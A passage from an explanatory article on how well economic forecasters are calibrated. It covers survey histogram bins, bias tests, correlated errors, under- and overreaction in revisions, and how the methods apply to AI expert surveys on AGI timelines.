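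Rounding also leaves some histograms with very few filled bins, and in those the questionnaire determines most of the measured uncertainty. If a panelist puts everything in one bin of width w, the triangular distribution usually fitted to it has a standard deviation of w/√24. That is 0.10 for a half-point bin and 0.41 for a two-point bin, whatever she believes. Such histograms are rare, about 1% of the ECB's and 2% of the American ones. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), a study of the ECB's survey, reports that its panelists fill nearly six bins on average.

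### Open-ended bins and the choice of curve

The lowest and highest bins have no outer limit, so researchers must assume one to calculate a variance. By convention, they make the open bin either as wide as its neighbour or twice as wide. Suppose a panelist puts 70% on inflation between 3.5% and 4.0% and 30% on anything higher. Calculated from bin midpoints, her standard deviation is 0.23 percentage points under the first convention and 0.34 under the second.

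This matters most when the economy moves outside the range the organisers expected. In early 2009, forecasts of euro-area growth were concentrated in the ECB's lowest bin. In 2022, US panelists put much of their probability for that year's inflation in the highest bin, which is one reason their measured uncertainty looks low. Bassetti and colleagues found that in some US surveys before 1992, as many as 90% of panelists used an open bin for inflation. Since then the average has been about 20%, with peaks above 40%. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is a safer measure because, as Clements and colleagues point out, an open bin does not affect it unless a panelist puts more than 25% there.

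The choice of curve matters even when the open bins are empty. The generalized beta curve treats every reported zero as exact, and it can fit badly. In 2019 one panelist gave some probability to US output shrinking by 1% to 2% in 2020 and a higher probability to growth of 1% to 3%, but none to anything in between. Bassetti and colleagues allow for such cases by describing each belief as a mixture of two normal distributions. For three of their four example histograms, both the beta curve and a single normal curve fall outside the set of curves that are plausible under their method.

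Del Negro writes in Liberty Street Economics that the choice of fit makes "a big difference", especially at long horizons. The beta fit gives lower estimates of uncertainty, which makes panelists look more overprecise. AI Impacts faces a similar choice when it fits a curve to three points from each ESPAI respondent.

Fitting a better curve does not remove the effect of the bins. The New York Fed method still assumes that each panelist has a distribution in mind and reports a noisy version of it. In Del Negro's results, average uncertainty about next year's inflation settles at a lower level around 2015, soon after the bins narrowed. The evidence on growth is less clear. Bassetti and colleagues see no obvious break at the bin changes before 2020, whereas Knüppel and Pavlova see a noticeable drop in 1992.

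### Which findings survive

Comparisons over time are the least reliable. US panelists' uncertainty about inflation since 2020 looks lower than in the 1980s and 1990s, but after adjusting for bin width it is above its long-run average. The finding that panelists are underprecise within the year is also fragile, at least for inflation, because the table above implies that half-point bins would reverse it for forecasts two quarters ahead.

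Campbell and Moore's result and the ECB panelists' mistaken zeros do not depend on fitting a curve. A stated probability should match how often the outcome falls in the bin, however wide the bin is, so those failures are real. But their size could change with the bins, because panelists do not fully adjust their probabilities when the bins change. Comparisons between panelists in the same survey are safer because everyone had the same bins. Even so, differences in reporting habits may hide some of the relationship between stated uncertainty and errors.

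The evidence of overprecision is more robust for growth two years ahead, where the variance ratio stays above 1 even with two-point bins. Knüppel and Pavlova also find that stated uncertainty is too small for both growth and inflation at horizons of four quarters or more, with or without their adjustment. This result excludes growth in 2020 and inflation in 2022, which had the most extreme errors. No single bin width could make the panel well calibrated at every horizon, because bins wide enough for next year's growth would make the late forecasts of the current year far too wide. Knüppel and Pavlova therefore propose bins that start at 2 points for inflation and 2.5 for growth and narrow to 1 point by the end of the target year.

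But using the same bins at every horizon may help produce the horizon pattern. If a panelist's belief and her bins both became twice as wide, she would face the same task with different labels, so her stated standard deviation should double. Doubling the bins alone multiplies it by 2^0.56, or 1.47. A panelist who becomes twice as uncertain while the bins stay the same would therefore state only 36% more uncertainty (2/1.47 = 1.36).

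Clements's figures fit this surprisingly well. As the forecast horizon shortened from eight quarters to one, typical errors fell to 16% of their starting level for growth and 23% for inflation. If private uncertainty fell equally fast, stated standard deviations should have fallen to 45% and 52%. They fell to 46% and 57%. The histograms alone can't establish that the panelists' private beliefs were well calibrated, because Clements's explanation, that panelists overlook how much the early quarters determine the annual figure, could produce a similar pattern.

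Evidence from outside the histograms suggests that at least some of the overprecision is real. The finance chiefs answered without bins, and their intervals were still far too narrow. Clements and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld of how the central banks of the UK, Brazil, Hungary and Sweden judged the uncertainty of their own inflation forecasts. Those banks did not use survey bins, yet they too tended to overstate their uncertainty at short horizons and understate it at long ones.

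Long-horizon forecasts are therefore probably overprecise, but the size of the effect is much less certain than a single variance ratio suggests. Whether a distribution is too narrow because of the forecaster's beliefs or the questionnaire matters less to people who use the forecasts, since they need to widen it either way. But a correction factor applies only to answers collected in the same way. A factor estimated from one-point bins would be too small for half-point bins, and neither bin size would necessarily give the right factor for a survey that asks for percentiles.

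## Bias, and how to tell it from narrow intervals

An interval can also miss too often because it is in the wrong place. Suppose a forecaster states a normal distribution with the right standard deviation but a centre that is one standard deviation too low. The top of her 80% interval is 0.28 standard deviations above the true centre, and the bottom is 2.28 below it. The interval contains 60% of outcomes, with 39% above it and 1% below. A colleague with the right centre and a variance ratio of 2 has similar coverage, 64%, but 18% of outcomes fall on each side of his interval.

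The biased forecaster's variance ratio is also 2, because average squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias. Outcome percentiles distinguish bias from narrow intervals. The table below gives the share of outcomes in each part of the stated distribution. In the last column, the centre is one stated standard deviation too low and the errors also have twice the stated variance.

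| Position of the outcome | Well calibrated | Too narrow | Centre too low | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 10th percentile | 10% | 18% | 1% | 5% |
| 10th to 50th | 40% | 32% | 15% | 19% |
| 50th to 90th | 40% | 32% | 45% | 34% |
| Above the 90th percentile | 10% | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| Average outcome percentile | 50 | 50 | 76 | 72 |

Distributions that are too narrow leave too many outcomes at both ends, while distributions centred too low leave too many at the top, as in some AI forecasts. If the intervals are only too narrow, a miss is equally likely to be high or low, so six independent misses would all fall on the same side only 3% of the time. But at 64% coverage, it takes about sixteen independent outcomes to get six misses. Counting the outcomes above the median uses more of the data, because it includes outcomes that fell inside the interval. The biased forecaster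 would see 84% of outcomes above her median, compared with 50% for her colleague.

This check can fail if the bias changes direction. If a forecaster's centre is one standard deviation too low in half the years and one too high in the other half, 20% of her outcomes fall in each tail and 30% in each middle band. These shares nearly match the "too narrow" column. Analysts can distinguish a changing bias from narrow intervals only by looking at the outcomes in date order, because the bias produces runs of high outcomes and runs of low ones.

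In *Time-dependent Bias in the Fed's Greenbook Forecasts*, Ericsson, Hood and colleagues found that Federal Reserve staff's one-quarter-ahead forecasts of output growth, inflation and unemployment had a bias that changed over time. Standard tests, which average the errors over the whole period, typically detected no bias. Using a method that looks for unusual errors at every date, the researchers found large biases that depended on the variable and the phase of the business cycle.

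### Optimism and pessimism in the euro area

In *Are macroeconomic forecasters optimists or pessimists?*, Huang, Pilbeam and Pouliot (2022) studied the ECB's survey from its start in 1999 to the second quarter of 2020. They concluded that panelists tended to be optimistic about growth but pessimistic about inflation and unemployment. Their measure of optimism compares a panelist's point forecast with her own histogram, not with the outcome.

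A histogram shows only which bin contains the median or a quartile, not its exact value. In earlier work on the US survey, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) looked at the roughly 10% of point forecasts that fell outside the range where the forecaster's own median, mean or mode could lie. Those forecasts were more often above the range for growth and below it for inflation, both of which are optimistic. Huang and colleagues objected that so few cases could be mistakes or chance. They instead took all the current-year point forecasts and counted how many fell in the bin containing the forecaster's 25th percentile and how many fell in the bin containing the 75th. The ranges below span the year's four quarterly surveys.

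| Variable | In the 25th-percentile bin | In the 75th-percentile bin |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 29% to 50% | 59% to 76% |
| Inflation | 42% to 62% | 56% to 81% |
| Unemployment | 44% to 63% | 52% to 71% |

One bin can contain both quartiles, so some forecasts count twice. The result for unemployment is weak, and in the third-quarter surveys it reverses slightly (59% against 57%).

Point forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment all tend to be on the high side of the histogram. That is optimistic for growth but pessimistic for inflation and unemployment, so a generally cheerful or gloomy outlook would not explain it. The pattern may have more to do with how panelists choose a single number. Suppose a panelist's penalty per point of error is c₁ for forecasting too low and c₂ for forecasting too high. Her best point forecast is then the c₁/(c₁ + c₂) quantile of her distribution. If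 the penalty for forecasting too low is three times as large, that is the 75th percentile, even though she thinks the outcome will probably be lower.

Habit also seems to play a part. Among panelists whose growth forecast was above the range where their histogram's median could lie, 32% were above it again in the next survey, compared with 8% of those who had been inside it. The error could also be in the histograms, since Clements found that late in the year, US panelists' point forecasts were closer to the truth than their histogram means.

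None of this shows whether euro-area outcomes fell above or below the forecasts. In the US survey, Campbell and Moore found little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal.

Huang and colleagues also compared the average stated standard deviation with the standard deviation of the errors in the panel's median forecast. They subtracted the average error first, so a constant bias cannot affect the comparison. The standard deviation of the errors was larger than the stated one at every horizon from one to eight quarters. It was 3.8 to 5.1 times as large for growth, 1.8 to 2.3 times for inflation and 1.6 to 2.3 times for unemployment. Using the panel's mean or mode instead of its median made little difference. In Clements's figures, by contrast, US panelists overstated their uncertainty for forecasts within the year.

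Some of that contrast probably comes from the ECB's narrower bins, but the euro-area errors are puzzlingly large. Between eight quarters ahead and one, errors in US growth forecasts shrank to 18% of their starting level, but those in the euro area shrank only to 53%, even though most of the year has passed by the last survey. The ECB asks about the whole calendar year, but Huang and colleagues describe the responses as forecasts of year-end values. If they compared calendar-year forecasts with year-end outcomes, large errors would remain even in the final survey.

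The growth figures are extreme enough to warrant some caution at any horizon. If errors were five times the stated size, 80% intervals would contain about 20% of outcomes, which is worse than the finance chiefs' 36%. Overprecision one and two years ahead is better established, because Kenny and colleagues also found it for growth and inflation.

### Shared errors and effective sample size

Most forecasters miss the same events. Growth during the 2008 recession was far below what they had expected a year or two earlier. In 2020 the pandemic caused a collapse in output that the previous year's forecasts did not allow for. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) describes how forecasters then cut their forecasts and the economy recovered faster than they expected. The forecasts went from much too high to too low within months. In 2021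 and 2022 inflation rose sharply, and forecasters raised their inflation forecasts too little.

How much evidence a panel loses through shared misses depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth

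n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, which is its effective sample size. If forty forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 40/24.4, or about 1.6. Adding people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.67. The 2,778 AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI would not reach 1.67 on any one milestone if their errors were equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low".

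The right ρ depends on what the analyst is averaging. A test for bias averages errors, but coverage averages hits and misses, which are less strongly correlated because a hit doesn't show which side of the centre the outcome was on. With normal errors and well-calibrated 80% intervals, a correlation of 0.6 between errors corresponds to about 0.24 between hits. The forty forecasters are then equivalent to about four independent forecasters for checking coverage, but fewer than two for checking bias.

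Forty panels of forty people, each in a different and unrelated year, would produce 1,600 forecasts, equivalent to about 66 independent tests of bias. The economic surveys contain fewer independent tests because their long-horizon forecasts overlap and a recession or an inflation surge can affect several years in a row.

A moderate bias is hard to detect even in a long survey. In Clements's data, the panel's average forecast of growth eight quarters ahead had a typical error of 1.61 points, over fewer than thirty years. Even if the errors were independent from year to year, their average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. An apparent constant bias of less than about 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

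### Whether a past bias can be corrected in advance

One unusual year can make forecasts look persistently biased. If growth is five points below the forecast in one year and the errors in the other nine average zero, the ten-year average error is half a point. Lowering every later forecast by half a point would help only if such years keep occurring.

More generally, suppose an analyst shifts the forecasts by k, her estimate of the past bias, and the bias in the next period turns out to be b. The correction changes the average squared error by

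(b − k)² − b² = k² − 2bk.

If k is positive, this is an improvement only when b is greater than k/2, so the future bias must have the same sign as the past one and be more than half as large. A half-size correction helps if more than a quarter of the past bias persists, but it helps less than a full correction if the bias does not change.

In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) tested such corrections on US panelists' forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP in the current quarter. Between 1971 and 2023, outcomes exceeded forecasts by an average of 0.05 percentage points in the earliest complete data, 0.2 points in the first annual revision, and 1.2 points in the latest figures. The first difference could have been chance, but the other two were statistically significant.

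Croushore then went through the survey as an analyst would have done at the time, estimating the average error over the previous five or ten years in each quarter and adding it to the new forecast. When he estimated the bias from revised data and judged the results against early releases, the typical error rose by 39% with the five-year window and 33% with the ten-year one. When he used early releases for both steps, it rose by only 5% and 3%. Halving the corrections also made them less harmful, but did not improve the forecasts. Correcting only when a statistical test detected bias left the typical error almost unchanged in the early-release version. The corrections did reduce errors significantly when the target was the most recent version of the data. Otherwise they failed because the bias kept changing, so the average over the past few years predicted the next quarter's bias poorly.

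Eva and Winkler obtained a similar result for a wider set of variables. They first estimated the average error from ten years of data, then updated the estimate every quarter and used it to adjust the panel's average forecast for three quarters ahead. The adjustment increased the average squared error by 42% for GDP-price inflation, 7% for consumer-price inflation, 4% for growth and 3% for unemployment.

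Interest rates were the main exception. The same adjustment reduced the average squared error by 6% for the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, 30% for ten-year Treasury yields and 40% for yields on one class of corporate bonds. Rates had fallen for decades, and forecasters had repeatedly expected them to fall less than they did. This bias lasted long enough for an analyst to notice it and improve forecasts by correcting it. But the correction depended on rates continuing to fall, and it would have moved forecasts the wrong way in 2022, when rates rose sharply.

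The bias in inflation forecasts can change over time. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor summarises work with Roman Frydman that found several shifts in US panelists' average inflation error between 1970 and 2021. Tests in the early 1980s suggested that forecasts were biased, and some economists treated this as established. Croushore reports in *Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions* (2012) that later data reversed those results, and that whether forecasts appear biased still depends on the period and on which release of the data counts as the outcome.

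These failures don't rule out a better correction. *Bias Tracker*, a website that uses a machine-learning method by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), compares the US panel's median four-quarter forecasts of inflation and growth with machine forecasts for the same horizon. The method measures bias before the outcome is known. Eva and Winkler acknowledge that it has improved on professional forecasts of both variables in data not used to train the algorithm. Some of the panel's errors therefore seem to be predictable, but predicting them takes more information than the average past error.

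An analyst who expects a bias but cannot predict its direction should widen the distribution instead of moving it. For the forecaster whose centre is equally likely to be one standard deviation too high or too low, multiplying the stated standard deviation by 1.41 raises the coverage of her 80% intervals from 60% to 79%. Moving the centre by one standard deviation would remove the bias in half the years and double it in the rest.

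## How forecasters revise, in economics and in AI

Forecasters can also respond too slowly or too strongly to news, which makes their revisions predictable. Nordhaus (1987) set out the usual test in *Forecasting Efficiency*. A forecast is weakly efficient if its past revisions don't help predict its next revision or its eventual error. The error is the sum of all the revisions still to come, counting the last step to the outcome, so if early revisions help predict later ones, they also help predict the error. For example, a forecast that starts 0.6 points too low might catch up in steps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

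Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated, so a forecast that had just gone up was likely to go up again.

### Why an average forecast lags behind the news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a regression that also measures the size of the lag:

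outcome − F(t) = c + β × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + noise,

where F(t) is the panel's average forecast at time t for a given future period. If revisions are the right size, β is 0. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the latest revision, so the revision was too small. If β is negative, the revision was too large. For the US SPF's average inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the panel raised its average forecast from 2.0% to 2.4%, inflation therefore tended to come in at about 2.9%.

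Suppose the average forecast moves a fraction G of the way from its old value to the best forecast anyone could make with full information. The remaining distance is (1 − G)/G times the revision, so the coefficient β equals (1 − G)/G. A β of 1.23 gives a G of 0.45, so the panel's average forecast moves a little less than halfway.

This could happen in two ways. Each quarter, 45% of forecasters might update fully while the rest do nothing, in which case each forecaster would go six to seven months between updates on average. Or everyone might update every quarter, but only partly, because they know their information is unreliable. The second is more plausible for professionals. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that only about 5% of US panelists' inflation forecasts stayed the same from one quarter to the next.

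If the second account is right, the average forecast can lag even if no forecaster makes a mistake. A forecaster with noisy information should give it only partial weight. Averaging the panel's forecasts cancels most of the noise but not each forecaster's caution, so the average moves less than the panel's combined information warrants.

The lag also varies over time. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that it shrank during the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, was shortest around 1983–84, and grew again as the economy became calmer. It also shrank a few quarters into recessions, and forecasters showed little lag after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People seem to update faster when the news is large and obvious. A correction for the lag estimated in quiet years would therefore be too large after a shock.

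### How individuals can overreact while their average underreacts

A forecaster always knows her own latest revision, however poor the rest of her information is. If she updates correctly, β should be 0 in a regression on her forecasts alone. Bordalo and colleagues tested this on 22 series from the US SPF and Blue Chip, a commercial survey of about 40 financial institutions. For the average forecasts, β was positive in 17 series. For individual forecasts, it was negative in 14, which means individuals tended to revise too much. The table shows eight of the series, all from the SPF.

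| Forecast | β for the average forecast | β for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Real GDP | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| GDP-price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Consumer-price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The same people can produce both patterns. Suppose everyone on a large panel starts with an inflation forecast of 2%, and the true figure has a variance of 1 around it. Each forecaster then receives a private signal, such as a report from clients, that equals the true figure plus independent noise with a variance of 3. The correct weight on the signal is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. But these forecasters are overconfident. They believe the noise has a variance of only 1, so they give the signal a weight of 0.5.

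If inflation is going to be 3%, the signals average 3%, but the panel's average forecast rises only halfway, from 2% to 2.5%. A forecaster whose own signal was 5% goes up to 3.5% and overshoots. The panel as a whole has underreacted to its members' combined information, even though each member has overreacted to their own.

| | Correct weight (0.25) | Overconfident weight (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| β for individuals | 0 | −0.5 |
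| β for the average forecast | 3 | 1 |
| Individual's average squared error | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Variance the individual states | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average squared error of the panel's average | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecasters have a variance ratio of 2, so one mistake about the quality of their information has made their intervals too narrow and their revisions too large. Each forecaster is also less accurate as a result, but their average is more accurate because it moves further towards the truth and the extra noise cancels out. This benefit depends on the noise being independent, since the average would also have overshot if everyone had misread the same report.

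The individual results also show that deliberate smoothing cannot be the main reason the average forecast is sluggish, although it could play a part for unemployment and short-term interest rates. Coibion and Gorodnichenko point out that forecasters may revise slowly on purpose, because clients dislike advisers who keep changing their story. If a forecaster minimises her squared error plus α times her squared revision, the regression gives a β of exactly α, so the average forecast looks sluggish even with perfect information. But each individual's β would then be positive too, and in most series it is negative.

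Careless answers could produce a negative β without any overreaction. If a panelist types a figure 0.2 points too high, her measured revision rises by 0.2 and her measured error falls by the same amount. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at a different one, and the negative relationship remained strong.

The result for inflation is less settled. Bordalo and colleagues' pooled estimate for GDP-price inflation, 0.18, is too imprecise to distinguish from 0. Using year-ahead forecasts from 1970 to 2020, Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, estimated −0.20 for individual forecasters and 1.12 for the average forecast. One difference is that they allowed each forecaster to have her own average error. Without that allowance, permanent optimists and pessimists push β upwards. An optimist starts too high, keeps revising down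 as the data arrive, and still ends too high, so she appears to underreact to news.

### Too much trust in one's own information

Broer and Kohlhas argue that forecasters are overconfident, both overrating their own information and thinking it is better than other people's. The evidence for the second comes from how forecasters respond to public information. US panelists overreacted to the previous survey's average forecast and to the latest inflation figure, but underreacted to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate. A general tendency to overreact would not produce this mixture.

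Forecasters who underestimate other people's information can underreact or overreact to public figures, because many of those figures reflect what other people know. A forecaster who thinks that others are poorly informed will treat their average forecast as unreliable and give it too little weight, which makes her underreact. But she will also expect the average to respond weakly to real changes, so when it moves she infers that something large has happened, which makes her overreact. Either effect can be stronger.

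Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separated private from public information more directly. The Philadelphia Fed prints the latest official data on its questionnaire, and each panelist has usually forecast those figures in the previous round. The difference between the official figure and a panelist's forecast is the public news for that panelist. Adam and colleagues used 14 such series to split each revision into a response to public news, a response that depended on the panelist's earlier forecast, and a remainder, which they take to be mostly private information.

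For nearly all variables and horizons, panelists overreacted to the remainder. They mostly underreacted to public news, and they always stayed too close to their earlier forecasts. Overconfidence can also explain the last result, because an earlier forecast contains old private information that the panelist overrates too. In the models that fit the data best, forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of 2 to 5, compared with 1.7 in the example above.

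If the remainder is noisy private information, a panelist should forecast more accurately by replacing her own remainder with the panel's average. Adam and colleagues found that this substitution reduced errors for almost every variable and horizon, while keeping only the part peculiar to her increased them. This is good evidence that the private part of a revision is mostly noise. But panelists may not believe in their private information, since a forecaster who wants to stand out from her competitors would also rely on it.

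Fuhrer disagrees that individuals overreact. Using individual answers from the US and ECB surveys and a survey of American consumers, he concluded that people significantly underreact to new information and that their forecasts stay anchored to a long-run average or some other salient figure. Part of the disagreement is about which information counts as new. Adam and colleagues also find that panelists stay too close to their old forecasts and mostly underreact to published data, but that their total revisions are usually too large because they contain so much private noise. Broer and Kohlhas's own estimate for individual growth forecasts in the euro area is positive (0.41), which indicates underreaction. The finding that average forecasts move slowly is therefore better established than individual overreaction, which is common but has clear exceptions.

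### When stated uncertainty rises

Forecasters revise their stated uncertainty as well as their central forecasts. In the simplest model of learning, beliefs and news are both normally distributed, and precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up:

precision after the news = precision before + precision of the news.

News cannot have negative precision, so a panelist's stated variance for a given year's growth should never rise during the year. On average it falls, though more slowly than the errors do, as Clements found. Manzan (2021), in *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?*, followed individual panelists in the two central banks' surveys up to 2013 and found that their stated variances often rose. The model failed tests for 45% of US panelists' growth forecasts and 62% of their inflation forecasts, and for about three-quarters of both in the ECB's survey.

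The clearest American case is from late 2003. On 30 October the government reported that output had grown at an annual rate of 7.2% in the third quarter, the fastest since 1984. Of the 20 panelists who answered both before and after the report, 13 stated more uncertainty about 2003 growth in the later survey, even though only one quarter of the year's data was still to come. The standard deviation of the panel's combined histogram fell from 0.80 to 0.68 points over the same period, so the average did not reflect the increased uncertainty of most individuals.

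The bins caused some of these increases. Four of the panelists had put 100% on growth of 2% to 3% and then moved some of that probability to the next bin up. If a forecaster first thinks growth is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 3%, and later anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, she is no less certain than before. But her report has to change from 100% in one bin to 50% in each of two. Manzan found that increases were most common after a panelist had used only a few bins, but many remained when he left out histograms with one or two bins.

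Some increases in uncertainty are also reasonable. A forecaster who gives a recession a 5% chance may see alarming data and rightly move to 50%, which leaves her less certain than before. The normal model excludes such cases because it assumes she knows in advance how reliable the news will be. Still, a forecaster who updates correctly can't expect news to make her less certain on average.

### How much a probability should move

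*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this principle into a test that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster knew. If p is the forecaster's probability that some event will happen, uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

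The proof takes one line. If p changes to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p before the news arrives. Her expected value of q must equal p, because otherwise she should already have changed her forecast. So the right-hand side is zero on average.

The chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0, and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, and total movement is 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

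Suppose a forecaster's probability for some event goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 1 when the event happens. Her movement is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.22, but her uncertainty fell by only 0.16. This can happen even if she didn't move too much, because the equality holds for the average over everything that could have happened, not for each possibility. The table shows a process in which all her probabilities are exactly right.

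| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 15% | 0.34 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 20% | 0.22 |

The movements, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.16. A perfect forecaster would follow the path in question one time in five. A single path is evidence against a forecaster only if its movement is very large. Movement can't be negative, so if its average is 0.16, it can exceed 3.2 at most 5% of the time. To reach 3.2, a forecaster would have to swing between 20% and 80% about nine times. No single path can show that someone moved too little.

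The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or forgetting earlier information, while underreacting or clinging to a first impression usually produces too little movement. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. The geopolitical result resembles what Bordalo and colleagues found for individual economists, although random error in the answers also adds movement.

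### Why a median date is hard to test

AI surveys usually report a respondent's median year for a milestone, the year by which they give it a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who updates correctly can sometimes predict how that year will change. Suppose she thinks a capability has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. Her median is then twenty years away. If a year passes without the capability, her median is still twenty years away, so the date has moved one year later. She could have predicted that shift with 97% confidence.

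Her probability that the capability will arrive within the original twenty years does pass the test. It falls from 50% to 48% if the capability doesn't arrive in the first year and jumps to 100% if it does. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two revised probabilities average 50%.

Median dates also have no natural scale for judging how large a revision is. A forecaster who puts 49% on 2030 and 51% on 2100 has a median of 2100, but if she moves two points of probability to 2030, her median moves 70 years earlier. Augenblick and Rabin proved that if a forecaster reports only a quantity's expected value, and not how uncertain she is, any sequence of forecasts, however volatile, could be very likely even if she updates correctly. A probability avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1 and determines the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p).

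The question therefore has to specify a fixed calendar year. ESPAI's fixed-date questions are usually about a set number of years ahead, so the target years change with each survey. An analyst tracking the probability of some capability by 2040 has to estimate it from a fitted curve.

### What AI experts' revisions show so far

Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, the 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the 50% year for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both shifts followed the same year's news, but the difference in size is what one would expect from median dates, because a modest change in probability moves the median a long way when a distribution stretches thinly over centuries.

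It is also unclear how much individual researchers changed their minds. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, so the change in forecasts reflects both revised views and a different mix of respondents. Comparing only researchers from the two original venues would remove some of the difference in respondents, but those who chose to answer in 2023 may still differ from those who answered the year before.

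Following the same people avoids most of this problem. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues recontacted researchers who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. The researchers' 50% year had moved in the opposite direction, from 2062 to 2076. The steady-chance forecaster would have given a year three years later because three years had passed, so perhaps 11 of the 14 years need another explanation. These respondents became more cautious before the recent surge in AI progress, and the later samples became less cautious after it. Because different people answered, this apparent reversal is not evidence that any of them had overreacted.

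LEAP provides the best evidence of real revision, because the same panelists answered the same question about the same year. The question concerns AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists spread their probability over the levels. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these were the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

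| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest, in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of them had probably learned something, and others may have forgotten their earlier answer. Random error adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If a panelist's true belief never changed, but each answer contained an independent error of about 10 percentage points, every repetition would add about 0.02 of movement. After eight repetitions, the total would equal all the movement expected from a forecast that starts at 20%.

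One round of revisions cannot show whether the panel moved too little or too much. A shift of 0.20 may have been the right response to nine months of AI progress. If LEAP repeats the question and the average keeps rising, that would suggest the lag Coibion and Gorodnichenko found, although a run of surprisingly fast progress could produce the same pattern. Superforecasters also closed about half of their gap with the experts. If they had expected to move towards the experts, they should have done so straight away.

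The repeated question suits Augenblick and Rabin's test. The test also works for several possible outcomes if the analyst adds up movement and uncertainty over all the levels. The analyst has to run it on each panelist's own answers, because opposite changes cancel in an average. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement is at least 3. An event that starts at 20% should contribute 0.16 to that total, so reaching 3 would take about 19 resolved questions. Adding panelists doesn't replace adding questions, since they all react to the same AI news.

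In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists also made forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. They gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047. The experts' figures imply a probability of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50%. If the experts answered 90% and 2050 in the next survey, that probability would rise to about 45% even though the date stayed the same.

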